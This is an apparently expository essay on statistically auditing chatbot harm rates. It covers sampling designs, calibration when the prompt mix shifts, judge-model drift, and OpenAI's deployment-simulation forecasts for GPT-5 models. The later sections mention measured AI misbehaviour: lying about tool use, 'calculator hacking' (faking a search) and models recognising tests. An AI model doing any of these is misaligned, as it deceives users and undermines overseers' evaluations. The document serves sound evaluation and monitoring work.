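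Liu recommends the stratified Wilson interval, which Xin Yan and Xiao Gang Su published in 2010. The Wilson interval for a single group contains the true rates that are compatible with the observed one, so its upper limit is positive even if the sample contains no harm. The stratified version calculates an interval for each category, then averages the lower limits and the upper limits separately, weighted by traffic share. The estimates for all five categories are unlikely to err in the same direction at once, so each interval uses a multiplier of 0.98 instead of the usual 1.96.

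The interval runs from 0.42% to 1.07%. It extends further above the estimate than below it, which makes sense because the auditor is more likely to have missed a rare harm in coding than to have found too many. In Liu's simulations, this interval contained the true rate slightly more often than its stated confidence level.

The residual-based margin has the same weakness as the standard formula, so an auditor who balances on many totals can calculate both it and the Wilson interval and report the wider one. The Wilson interval is slightly wider than necessary because it ignores the small gain from balancing on language and week.

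### Several transcripts from one user

The million transcripts might come from 200,000 users, and transcripts from the same user tend to resemble one another. If the auditor draws transcripts individually, the margin of error for the log itself is still valid, because the draw is the only source of chance. A simple random sample of 2,000 would also contain few pairs from the same user, about eight if every user had five transcripts.

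If the auditor draws users first and reads m transcripts from each, the variance is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times that of a simple random sample, where ρ is the correlation between the labels of two transcripts from one user. With ten transcripts from each of 200 users and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The standard error is then 0.246 points instead of 0.178, and the 2,000 labels give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,050.

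The auditor must also account for users to generalize to people outside this log. Suppose one automated account produced 1,000 of the harmful role-play transcripts, or 16% of all harmful transcripts. About seven of them would enter the Neyman sample. They belong in the month's harm rate, but that rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points if the operator closed the account. The auditor should therefore report how many users produced the harmful transcripts. To compute a margin of error that treats users as a sample, the auditor sums each user's weighted residuals and then squares each sum.

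Discarding repeats after the draw would be a mistake because it lowers the inclusion probabilities of heavy users' transcripts. The draw itself can avoid repeats. In *Enhanced Cube Implementation For Highly Stratified Population*, Jauslin, Eustache and Tillé (2021) adapted the cube method to populations with very many strata, such as households from which a survey may take at most one person. If users replaced households and each transcript had a 1 in 500 chance of selection, no user with up to 500 transcripts could appear twice, and the weights would not change. In role-play, where the Neyman chance is 1 in 146, this would hold for users with up to 146 transcripts.

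The variance formula needs more labels than balancing conditions, so with 2,000 labels it cannot include the 200,000 users as strata. Leaving the users out should make the margin of error slightly too wide if each user's transcripts are alike.

In the donated health conversations, the rate of high-risk responses was much higher per user than per conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found them in 21% to 26% of conversations, depending on the country, but 52% to 62% of users had received at least one. If every user had had the average of about 12 health conversations and the risk had been independent, more than 90% of users would have received one. The actual share was lower, so use must have been uneven, the risk must have been clustered, or both. Because of the clustering, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their p-values as only indicative.

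### Harms too rare for 2,000 labels

Some harms are much rarer than 0.64%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in ChatGPT traffic. At that rate, a simple random sample of 2,000 contains 1.3 cases on average and has a 28% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 150 per 100,000, more than twice the true rate.

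Balancing would not help, and oversampling transcripts marked by a risk flag would not help enough. If the flagged transcripts make up 2% of the traffic and contain 60% of the cases, oversampling them reduces the standard error from 0.056 to 0.041 percentage points. The margin of error is then ±0.081 percentage points, still larger than the rate of 0.063%.

By Liu's rule of thumb, estimating a rate to within 20% of its true value takes about 100 positive labels. A simple random sample would need about 158,000 labels to find that many cases of harassment. Self-harm content, which Williams and colleagues put at 3.7 per 100,000 replies, would occur only 37 times in the log of one million transcripts. To measure such rates, OpenAI uses a judge model on at least about 200,000 conversations per model. This solves the shortage of labels but makes the judge's false positives the main concern.

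An auditor limited to 2,000 human labels can instead report an upper limit, combine several months of audits, or restrict the audit to a category where the harm is more common. Twelve months would yield about 15 cases of harassment, enough for a rough yearly rate. If all the harassment occurred in role-play, its rate there would be about 1.3%, and using all 2,000 labels on that category would find about 25 cases. But the auditor would have to know already that the other categories contained no harassment, which is usually one of the things the audit is meant to find out.

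### The closest published audits

No known published audit has followed this procedure. Most studies of deployed transcripts draw them at random and rely on automated labels. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* examined 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat transcripts, but first excluded those that were not in English or were tagged as adversarial or explicit, so its results cannot describe the harm rate of the full log. In *Who's in Charge?*, screening kept 7.35% of about 1.5 million Claude interactions, and automated classifiers processed the transcripts with no human review of the raw content. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations uniformly and suggest using stratified sampling in future to estimate rarer failures.

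The nearest match is an audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share data, half from September and half from December 2025. Four of the six authors work for Ash's developer. A judge model screened the conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians read those it flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed. The clinicians found three in which the user had received no crisis resources, all concerning self-harm without suicidal intent.

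To check for cases the judge had missed, clinicians also read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. Six involved suicide risk or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5%, or 100 failures in 20,000 conversations, compared with the three the clinicians found through the judge. Balancing the 600 on month, language or length would not have lowered that limit. To lower it, Stamatis and colleagues would have needed more labels, or a risk score good enough to show which unflagged conversations were worth reading.

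## The same audit after the prompt mix changes

Suppose the invented chatbot's log again contains one million transcripts in the second month, but users ask for less help with coding and writing and more health advice and role-play. The model is as harmful as before in every category.

| Category | Share, month 1 | Share, month 2 | Harm rate | Contribution, month 1 (points) | Contribution, month 2 (points) |
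|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Writing | 30% | 25% | 0.2% | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Information | 25% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Health and emotional support | 10% | 15% | 2% | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Role-play | 5% | 10% | 5% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.640 | 0.975 |

The overall rate has risen by half, so the old figure of 0.64% is now a third too low. The old margin of error, ±0.279 points, doesn't cover the new rate because it reaches only 0.92%. Balancing the first sample would not have prevented this error, because a balanced sample matches the totals of the log it came from, whereas calibration can use the totals of a later log.

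### Mix shift and within-category change

Any change in the harm rate between two months splits exactly into two sums:

$$p_2-p_1=\underbrace{\sum_h (W_{h,2}-W_{h,1})\,p_{h,1}}_{\text{mix shift}}+\underbrace{\sum_h W_{h,2}\,(p_{h,2}-p_{h,1})}_{\text{within-category change}}$$

In the table, the mix shift is 0.335 points and the within-category change is zero. If the role-play rate also rose from 5% to 8%, the overall rate would be 1.275%. The mix shift would still be 0.335 points, and the within-category change would be 10% of 3 points, or 0.30 points.

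*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same split to explain why a prediction model's errors increase. Because the new role-play traffic is both larger and more harmful, the split depends on which harm rates are used to calculate the effect of the mix shift. Using the new rates instead of the old ones would make that effect 0.485 points and leave 0.15 for the within-category change. An audit that reports the split should state which rates it uses.

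The split also depends on how finely the auditor divides the traffic. Suppose a fifth of role-play is sexually explicit, with a harm rate of 15%, and the rest has a rate of 2.5%, so the overall role-play rate is 5%. If the explicit share grows to 44%, the overall rate rises to 8%, although neither kind has become more harmful. An auditor with a single role-play category sees this as a within-category change, while one who separates the two kinds sees a mix shift and can correct for it using the old labels.

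### Calibrating old labels to new totals

To correct for a mix shift, the auditor keeps the 2,000 labels from the first month and calibrates their weights to the second month's category totals. Each role-play label represented 146 transcripts in the first month and now represents 292. Each health label goes from 227 to 341, and each coding label from 1,007 to 839. The typical Neyman sample from earlier, with 29 harmful transcripts, gave an estimate of 6,240 harmful transcripts in the first month. With the new weights, it gives 9,620, or 0.96%. The estimate averages 0.975% over all possible samples, so the bias is gone.

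The precision depends on how the auditor drew the first sample.

| Labels used to estimate the second month's rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 old labels, Neyman allocation | 0.184 |
| 2,000 old labels, proportional allocation | 0.279 |
| 2,000 new labels, simple random sample | 0.220 |
| 2,000 new labels, Neyman allocation for the new mix | 0.174 |

The old Neyman sample requires no new labels and gives a more precise estimate than 2,000 new labels drawn at random. Role-play now contributes most to the overall rate, and the Neyman sample has 343 role-play labels, compared with 100 in the proportional sample. Oversampling the harmful categories therefore also helps keep the estimate precise if those categories later make up a larger share of prompts.

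The auditor needs only the new totals for this, not the new transcripts. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) develops a general method for cases where the analyst has individual records from one population but only summary statistics from another. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) covers the case where the new items are available but unlabelled. It weights each labelled item by the odds that an item with the same features is unlabelled. For role-play, those odds are 100,000 to 343, which again gives a weight of 292.

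### What has to stay the same

No transcript from the second month could have entered the first month's sample, so the reweighted estimate relies on assumptions instead of known inclusion probabilities. It assumes that the harm rate in each category is the same in both months, that the old sample has labels for every category in the new log, and that the classifier sorts transcripts the same way in both months.

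An auditor who calibrates on several sets of totals at once needs a further assumption. Yang and Kim (2020), in *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling*, explain that when the sample was not drawn from the target population by a known design, a badly fitting regression can bias the estimate. Calibration then works only if either the outcome or the correct weights are a linear function of the calibration variables. They add that this is unlikely for outcomes that are not continuous.

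For example, suppose all the harm is in French health questions, which make up 1% of the traffic and have a harm rate of 20%, so the overall harm rate is 0.2%. Health questions and French transcripts each make up 10% of the traffic. In the second month those two shares stay the same, but half of the health questions are now in French. French health questions now make up 5% of the traffic, and the true overall harm rate rises to 1%. Calibrating on category and language leaves the weights unchanged because the totals for both are the same as before, so the estimate stays at 0.2%.

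### When a category becomes more harmful

If the role-play rate rises to 8%, the true overall rate is 1.275%, but the reweighted estimate still averages 0.975%. The weights match every known total whether or not the rate rises, so the error can't be detected from the totals. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for judge models. If two situations produce the same old labels and the same unlabelled new data, any procedure must give the same answer in both, and in one of them it will be wrong by at least half the difference between the true values. In this example, half the difference is 0.15 percentage points.

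The only reliable check is to label new role-play transcripts. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,050 role-play labels in each month, but the Neyman sample from the first month contains only 343. With so few labels to estimate the old rate, the auditor would detect the rise only about 72% of the time, even after labelling all 100,000 role-play transcripts in the second month.

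An auditor who tests for a change every week at the 5% level will eventually get a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many predicted ones to calculate a lower bound on the average error so far. The monitor raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the original error level by more than a set tolerance. The chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often the auditor checks.

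An auditor should monitor each category separately. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a drop in a system's answer quality on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the mild version at any of three labelling budgets, while one that tested each topic separately detected it at the same budgets.

### New kinds of request

Suppose 4% of the second month's traffic is of a new kind, such as requests to a shopping agent that the operator has just launched. The old sample contains no such transcripts, so its labels can't be used to estimate their harm rate, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The new traffic therefore contributes between 0 and 4 percentage points to the overall rate. If the other 96% keeps the second month's mix, the overall rate is between 0.94% and 4.94%, before accounting for sampling error.

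A few new labels narrow this range greatly. If the auditor labels 100 of the new transcripts and finds no harm, the 95% upper limit on the new transcripts' harm rate is about 3%, so the new transcripts contribute at most 0.12 points.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) accounts for this limit when it splits a performance change into parts. It compares error rates only on the kinds of input found in both populations, and has separate terms for the effects of moving from each population to these shared inputs. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024), on medical studies, divides the target population into well-represented, underrepresented and unrepresented groups. It uses weights only for the well-represented group, then tests how much the overall result could change under different assumptions about the other two.

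Underrepresented categories can distort the estimate as much as missing ones. Suppose the new kind of request already existed in the first month and two examples of it were labeled. Each label would now represent 20,000 transcripts, so one harmful label would add 2 points to the estimate.

Describing transcripts in more detail makes these gaps more common. Afrin and Shihab tried to transfer corrections for judge models' confidence scores between eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and coding. They gave more weight to old examples whose questions were worded more like those in the new task. But a simple classifier could usually tell the two tasks' questions apart perfectly, so there was almost no overlap for the weighting to use. After the usual limits on extreme weights, the weights were nearly equal and the correction was no better than without them. In an artificial test where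 the two populations overlapped, the same weighting reduced the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.324 to 0.256.

Broad prompt categories almost always overlap between the old and new prompt mixes, but they can hide a new kind of request. A classifier with no shopping category may put the shopping agent's transcripts under "information", and the audit would then apply that category's 0.4% rate to them. The auditor should therefore read a few transcripts that the classifier labeled with low confidence, and ask the operator what it has launched since the last audit.

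### Transcripts the auditor may not see

The same algebra applies to transcripts that the operator withholds. If a share u of the traffic is hidden, the overall rate is

$$p=(1-u)\,p_{\text{seen}}+u\,p_{\text{hidden}}$$

With a fifth of the traffic hidden and 0.975% of the remaining transcripts harmful, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.78% to 20.78%. The range narrows if we assume, for example, that the hidden transcripts are harmful at most twice as often as the others. The overall rate is then at most 1.17%.

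Real exclusions are extensive. Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, enterprise accounts and the API. They state that their rates best represent this filtered traffic. Users' choices about sharing data are not random. People may opt out because they discuss sensitive subjects, and enterprise accounts probably contain little role-play. Companies' defaults also differ. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI used consumer conversations for training unless the user opted out, while OpenAI protected enterprise data by default.

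Labelling more of the visible transcripts does not remove this bias. According to a formula in Yang and Kim's review, the bias of the visible average is

$$\text{bias}=r\,\sqrt{\frac{u}{1-u}}\;S$$

where S is the standard deviation of the labels and r is the correlation between being visible and being harmful. Suppose a fifth of the traffic is hidden and r is −0.02. At an overall harm rate of 0.975%, the visible average is then about 0.1 points too low. Perfect labels for all 800,000 visible transcripts would be about as accurate as labels for 10,000 transcripts drawn at random from the full log. A correlation of −0.02 sounds negligible, but in this example it means that the hidden transcripts are harmful 1.37% of the time and the visible ones 0.88%.

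The operator can help without revealing any text by running the category classifier on the hidden transcripts and releasing only the counts. The auditor can then calibrate to the totals for all traffic, which removes the part of the bias that comes from hidden and visible transcripts having different mixes of requests. The auditor must still assume that hidden role-play is as harmful as visible role-play, and cannot check this.

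### When the classifier or the judge changes

An update to the category classifier can look like a mix shift. Suppose the traffic is the same as in the first month, but a new version of the classifier counts some story-writing as role-play. Role-play appears to grow from 5% to 10% of the traffic, and writing to shrink from 30% to 25%. Calibrating the old labels to these totals gives an estimated harm rate of 0.88%, although the true rate is still 0.64%. To avoid this error, the auditor can run the new classifier on the 2,000 old transcripts before calibrating. Role-play under the new definition then has a harm rate of 2.6%, and the overall estimate returns to 0.64%.

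A judge model's overall error rate depends on the prompt mix even when the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful transcripts in every category. It wrongly flags 3% of harmless role-play, where violent fiction is common, 0.5% of harmless health transcripts and 0.1% of harmless transcripts in the other three categories. Its overall false-positive rate is then 0.28% in the first month and 0.44% in the second. If the auditor applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the second month with the first month's error rates, the estimated rate of harmful transcripts is 1.15%, but the true rate is 0.975%. Correcting each category separately and then combining the corrected rates gives the true rate, but it requires estimates of the judge's error rates in each category.

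Lee and colleagues compared several corrections for a situation in which the true rate changes but the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate do not. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased. The difference estimator used in prediction-powered inference did not. If r is the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, an average error measured in the first month leads to an estimate of

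$$\hat p_2=p_1+(r-f)(p_2-p_1)$$

for the second month, on average. The estimator therefore registers only a fraction r − f of any change. In their simulations, the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. If the true rate rose from 25% in the labelled set to 50% in the new data, the formula gives 40%. With a low false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 90%, the loss is only about a tenth of the change.

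The choice of correction matters for the risk flag in the worked audit, which marks 15.6% of role-play transcripts in the first month. It catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 13.3% of the others. If the rate of harmful role-play transcripts rises to 8% and those two rates stay the same, the flag marks 17.0%. Calibrating the old labels to the new number of flagged role-play transcripts raises the estimated harmful rate only from 5% to 5.2%, because this method assumes that a flagged transcript is as likely to be harmful as before. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 8%, but its standard error is about 4 points when the flag's two rates are estimated from the 343 old role-play labels. The rise in flags is still a useful warning, since 1,400 extra flags in 100,000 transcripts is far more than chance would produce.

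The judge may also change, because its provider can update the model without notice. Li proposes repeatedly sending the current judge a fixed set of human-labelled examples, called anchors, so that any change in their scores must come from the judge. Li tested this on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries by replacing one Gemini model with another, which moved most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five new items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test as each result arrives. In runs where nothing had changed, this gave false alarms 75% of the time on the answers and 67% on the summaries.

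For rare harms, 200 anchors would be too few. A judge whose false-positive rate had tripled from 0.1% to 0.3% would still flag none of 200 harmless anchors about 55% of the time. An auditor can instead run the old and new judges on tens of thousands of stored transcripts and have people check only the ones where the verdicts differ.

Fresh human labels avoid most of these problems, and adding a judge can make the estimate from them more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of a prediction-powered estimate in terms of the judge's error rates. In this example, combining the judge's verdicts on the whole second-month log with 2,000 new random human labels gives a standard error of 0.163 points, compared with 0.220 for the human labels alone. Both come from the second month, so the estimate does not depend on the old harm rates or the judge's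 old error rates.

### Doubly robust estimation

Calibration to new totals relies on the weights. An auditor could instead fit a model to the old labels, predict the harm in every new transcript and average the predictions. Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods:

$$\hat p_{\text{DR}}=\frac1{N_2}\sum_{k\in\text{new log}}\hat m(\mathbf x_k)+\frac1{N_2}\sum_{k\in\text{old sample}}w_k\,\bigl(y_k-\hat m(\mathbf x_k)\bigr)$$

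Here m̂ is the predicted probability of harm, N₂ is the size of the new log, and w_k is the number of new transcripts that a labelled transcript from the old log represents. The second sum corrects the predictions as in prediction-powered inference, except that the labels come from the old log. If the predictions are right, their errors average zero in every category, so the correction averages zero even if the weights are wrong. The correction removes the predictions' average error if the weights are right.

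Suppose a poor model predicts a harm rate of 4% in role-play, 2% in health and 0.5% in the other three categories. Its average prediction for the second month is 1.075%. The table shows the doubly robust estimate, averaged over samples, when the true rate is 0.975%.

| Predictions | Weights from the new category shares | Weights from the old category shares |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.975% | 0.975% |
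| Poor | 0.975% | 0.890% |

The estimate is biased only when both parts are wrong, but both come from the old labels, so both are wrong if a category becomes more harmful. If the role-play rate rises to 8%, the true value is 1.275%, but none of the four estimates change.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the method on ratings of chatbot conversations. In an experiment with the PRISM dataset, the labelled conversations came mostly from users who had been asked to discuss controversial topics, and the target conversations had no such guidance. GPT-5's ratings of helpfulness stood in for human ones. An experiment with the DICES dataset used human ratings of harmfulness. Its labelled conversations mostly involved a single type of harm, and its target conversations involved several. In both experiments the mix of raters also changed, and some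 ratings were missing. A judge model imitating particular kinds of people, or a simulation of such a model, provided extra predictions. The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so, averaged over the conditions tested.

| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 93% | 86% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 82% | 32% |
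| Recalibrated prediction-powered inference | 66% | 40% |
| PPI++ | 0% | 1% |

Prediction-powered inference fails here because it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population. The difference between the two doubly robust versions shows how hard it is to learn weights from text. Weighting without predictions was even worse, with an average error on PRISM of 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.3 for the unadjusted average and 0.5 for the better doubly robust method. An auditor with exact category counts can avoid much of this difficulty by calculating the weights instead of learning them.

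Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, studied a change of population combined with selective labels, where past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. They used data from a collection of more than 200,000 US intensive-care admissions to train a model at one hospital and estimate its error at three others with different patients. Hospitals record a test result only if a doctor orders the test, much as an auditor has labels only for transcripts that the operator releases and labellers can judge. In simulations based on these patients, the doubly robust estimator that corrected for both problems had the least bias at all three hospitals, while methods that corrected for only one were often wrong.

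They then broke the method's assumptions one at a time. The estimator remained nearly unbiased when some kinds of patient had few labels, and it had the least bias of the methods tested when the two populations overlapped poorly. But its bias grew steadily when the outcome became more or less likely for the same kind of patient, or when an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and whether anyone recorded that outcome. Every other method they tested also became biased in these two cases. In an audit, the first case corresponds to the role-play category becoming more harmful, and the second to users opting out because of what they discuss.

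### Dividing the budget

Reweighting needs no new labels, so the auditor can update the estimate every month as the category counts arrive. The auditor should collect new labels in the categories where a change in the harm rate would matter most. The table assumes 1,000 new labels in the second month.

| Category | Effect on the overall rate if the category's rate doubles (points) | Old labels to reuse | New labels |
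|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.025 | 298 | 50 |
| Writing | 0.05 | 422 | 50 |
| Information | 0.10 | 497 | 50 |
| Health and emotional support | 0.30 | none | 300 |
| Role-play | 0.50 | none | 450 |
| New kinds of request | unknown | none | 100 |

The estimate uses only new labels for health and role-play, and both old and new labels for coding, writing and information. If the rates have not changed, the standard error over the five familiar categories is 0.185 points. Using all 1,000 labels for a new Neyman sample and discarding the old labels would give 0.246. If the role-play rate has risen to 8%, the mixed estimate has a standard error of 0.200 points and is centred on the true rate.

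A test that finds no change in the role-play rate is weak grounds for combining the old and new role-play labels. With 343 old labels and 450 new ones, the test would fail to detect a rise from 5% to 8% about 60% of the time. Combining the labels would then make the overall estimate about 0.13 percentage points too low on average.

Afrin and Shihab's results also support collecting a few new labels over relying entirely on a transferred correction. In their main experiment, a correction fitted to one task made a judge's probabilities less accurate on another task in 34% of 448 transfers. Fitting a simpler correction to 16 labels from the new task made them less accurate in only 9%. Their judges were small models and each task had only 40 examples, but the pattern was similar when they repeated the experiment with answers from a different model.

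The weak point of this plan is the 150 new labels for coding, writing and information. Even if none is harmful, the combined rate in those categories could be as high as about 2%, which would add 1.5 points to the overall rate. That sample is large enough to detect a gross failure but not a doubling. The plan is therefore best suited to months in which the operator has changed neither the model nor its instructions. After a major update, any category may have changed, so the auditor should draw a new sample from all of them and use the old labels only to set the inclusion probabilities.

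## OpenAI's deployment simulation: harm rates as traffic changed

In the invented chatbot, the prompt mix changed while the model's harm rate in each category stayed the same. In practice, models and traffic change together. Williams and colleagues measured ChatGPT's harm rates under four successive models. They wanted to forecast a new model's rates before its release, and afterwards they compared the forecasts with real traffic. They used neither balancing nor calibration, but their errors show how much the harm rates in a large random sample from one period can differ from the rates in the next.

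### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation replays old conversations with a new model. The researchers sample user messages uniformly from the previous model's traffic and delete the rest of each conversation after that message. The new model then writes the next response, and a judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the use of tools. The share of responses that the judge flags is the forecast. After the release, the same judge with the same instructions labels a sample of the new model's real responses.

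The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 come from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March, and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample excludes some traffic, such as enterprise accounts.

Real conversations also avoid the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises an invented test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional tests.

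### Rates under four models

The table gives the measured rates per 100,000 responses for nine kinds of disallowed content, with the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 in the last column.

| Harm | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 92.1 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 36.5 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 25.1 |
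| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The rate of hateful outputs more than tripled with GPT-5.1, then halved, then doubled. Even a perfect measurement under one model would have been off by a factor of two or three as an estimate for the next.

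The rates for rarer harms are much less precise. In 700,000 responses, a rate of 110.2 means about 770 cases and a 95% margin of ±7%. A rate of 3.7 means about 26 cases, and the true rate could be from about 2.4 to 5.4. The apparent fall in self-harm from 5.0 to 3.7 may therefore be chance. For harms this rare, the judge's false positives could also make up much of the measured rate.

### How good the forecasts were

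Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three new models), the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The measured rates vary so widely that any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well. GPT-5.4's rates, for example, range from 2.2 per 100,000, for responses in which the model reasons that it is being tested, to 322 per 100,000 for fabricated facts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

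Williams and colleagues had registered a test against that simple assumption in advance. It scores a forecast rate p̂ by how improbable it makes the observed result of K flagged responses among N:

$$\text{score}=-\frac1N\Bigl[K\log\hat p+(N-K)\log(1-\hat p)\Bigr]$$

The simulation had the lower (better) score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly higher, so the test gave no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66).

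The average depends heavily on the common categories. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted 127 per 100,000, the old rate was 268 and the measured rate was 322. Without this category, the simulation would have done better than the old rate on average. It also did better in an earlier version of the analysis, though not significantly (p = 0.20), because a transcription error had recorded the old rate for fabricated facts as 74. The labels for this category may also be unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives for fabricated facts. For the eleven kinds of disallowed content, the simulation and the old rate were about equally good forecasts.

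The simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with lower error than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 categories. This comparison favors the simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those categories. The simulation's record on the direction of change is stronger evidence. For changes of this size across all three new models, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time, while a no-change forecast cannot predict direction.

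Another comparison came from OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consist of real prompts on which earlier models had failed. GPT-5.4's responses to the harassment prompts were unsafe 21% of the time, more than 300 times the rate in ordinary traffic. The test prompts have no known inclusion probabilities, so the results can't be weighted to estimate a harm rate. To predict rates from the tests, Williams and colleagues had to fit a curve relating earlier models' test scores to their measured rates. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the curve predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

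The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

An earlier forecast, published before the release, was also too low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the company's harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be even lower because ChatGPT has safeguards beyond the model's training, but the measured rate was 63.4 per 100,000. The researchers changed the simulation after the release but before looking at the real rates, and the new harassment forecast, 36.5, was further off.

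### Changed conversations or a poor simulation

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own period. This gives three rates:

- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 responding to conversations from GPT-5.2's period
- R, from GPT-5.4 responding in the simulation to conversations from its own period
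- P, from GPT-5.4's real responses

The total error is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac FP=\frac FR\times\frac RP$$

F and R come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so F/R reflects the change in conversations. R and P come from the same model and the same period, so R/P reflects the difference in environment. Suppose F is 20, R is 40 and P is 30. The old conversations halve the rate and the simulated environment raises it by a third, so the two errors partly cancel and the forecast is two-thirds of the true rate.

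For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that simulated responses went through different software from real ones, a problem they have since fixed.

Web searches and files are harder to reproduce because they keep changing. The researchers tested whether a language model could imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Given one real and one simulated session, another model had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to networks, the error rate rose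 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the 2.5-fold error means for mix shift

The ratio F/R is this study's closest measure of mix shift, but other factors also affect it. Requests may have changed within a category, for instance if role-play became more violent. The earlier replies in each conversation came from whichever model was in use at the time, so F/R partly reflects a difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For the rarest harms, F/R also partly reflects chance.

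With those reservations, an error of up to 2.5-fold is plausible for traffic samples taken about six weeks apart. In the invented chatbot, a change in the prompt mix alone raised the harm rate 1.5-fold. Calibrating the old labels to the new category totals might remove some of this error. Williams and colleagues did not try this. They counted every sampled conversation equally and report no shares for prompt categories. OpenAI could run the test with data it already has by classifying both sets of conversations and reweighting the older set to the category totals for March. If F then moved close to R, changes in the category mix would explain most of the error. If F barely moved, the important changes would be within the categories, and calibrating to category totals cannot correct for those. Either result would apply only to the traffic in the study.

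Rates also changed while a single model was in use, and in the median category they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. The largest changes, however, came with new models. The weekly variation could come from users, from OpenAI's updates to the standing instructions it gives its models, or from both. Some of it must also be due to chance. If a week's sample contains five cases of a harm on average, the count has a standard deviation of 2.2, or 45% of the average.

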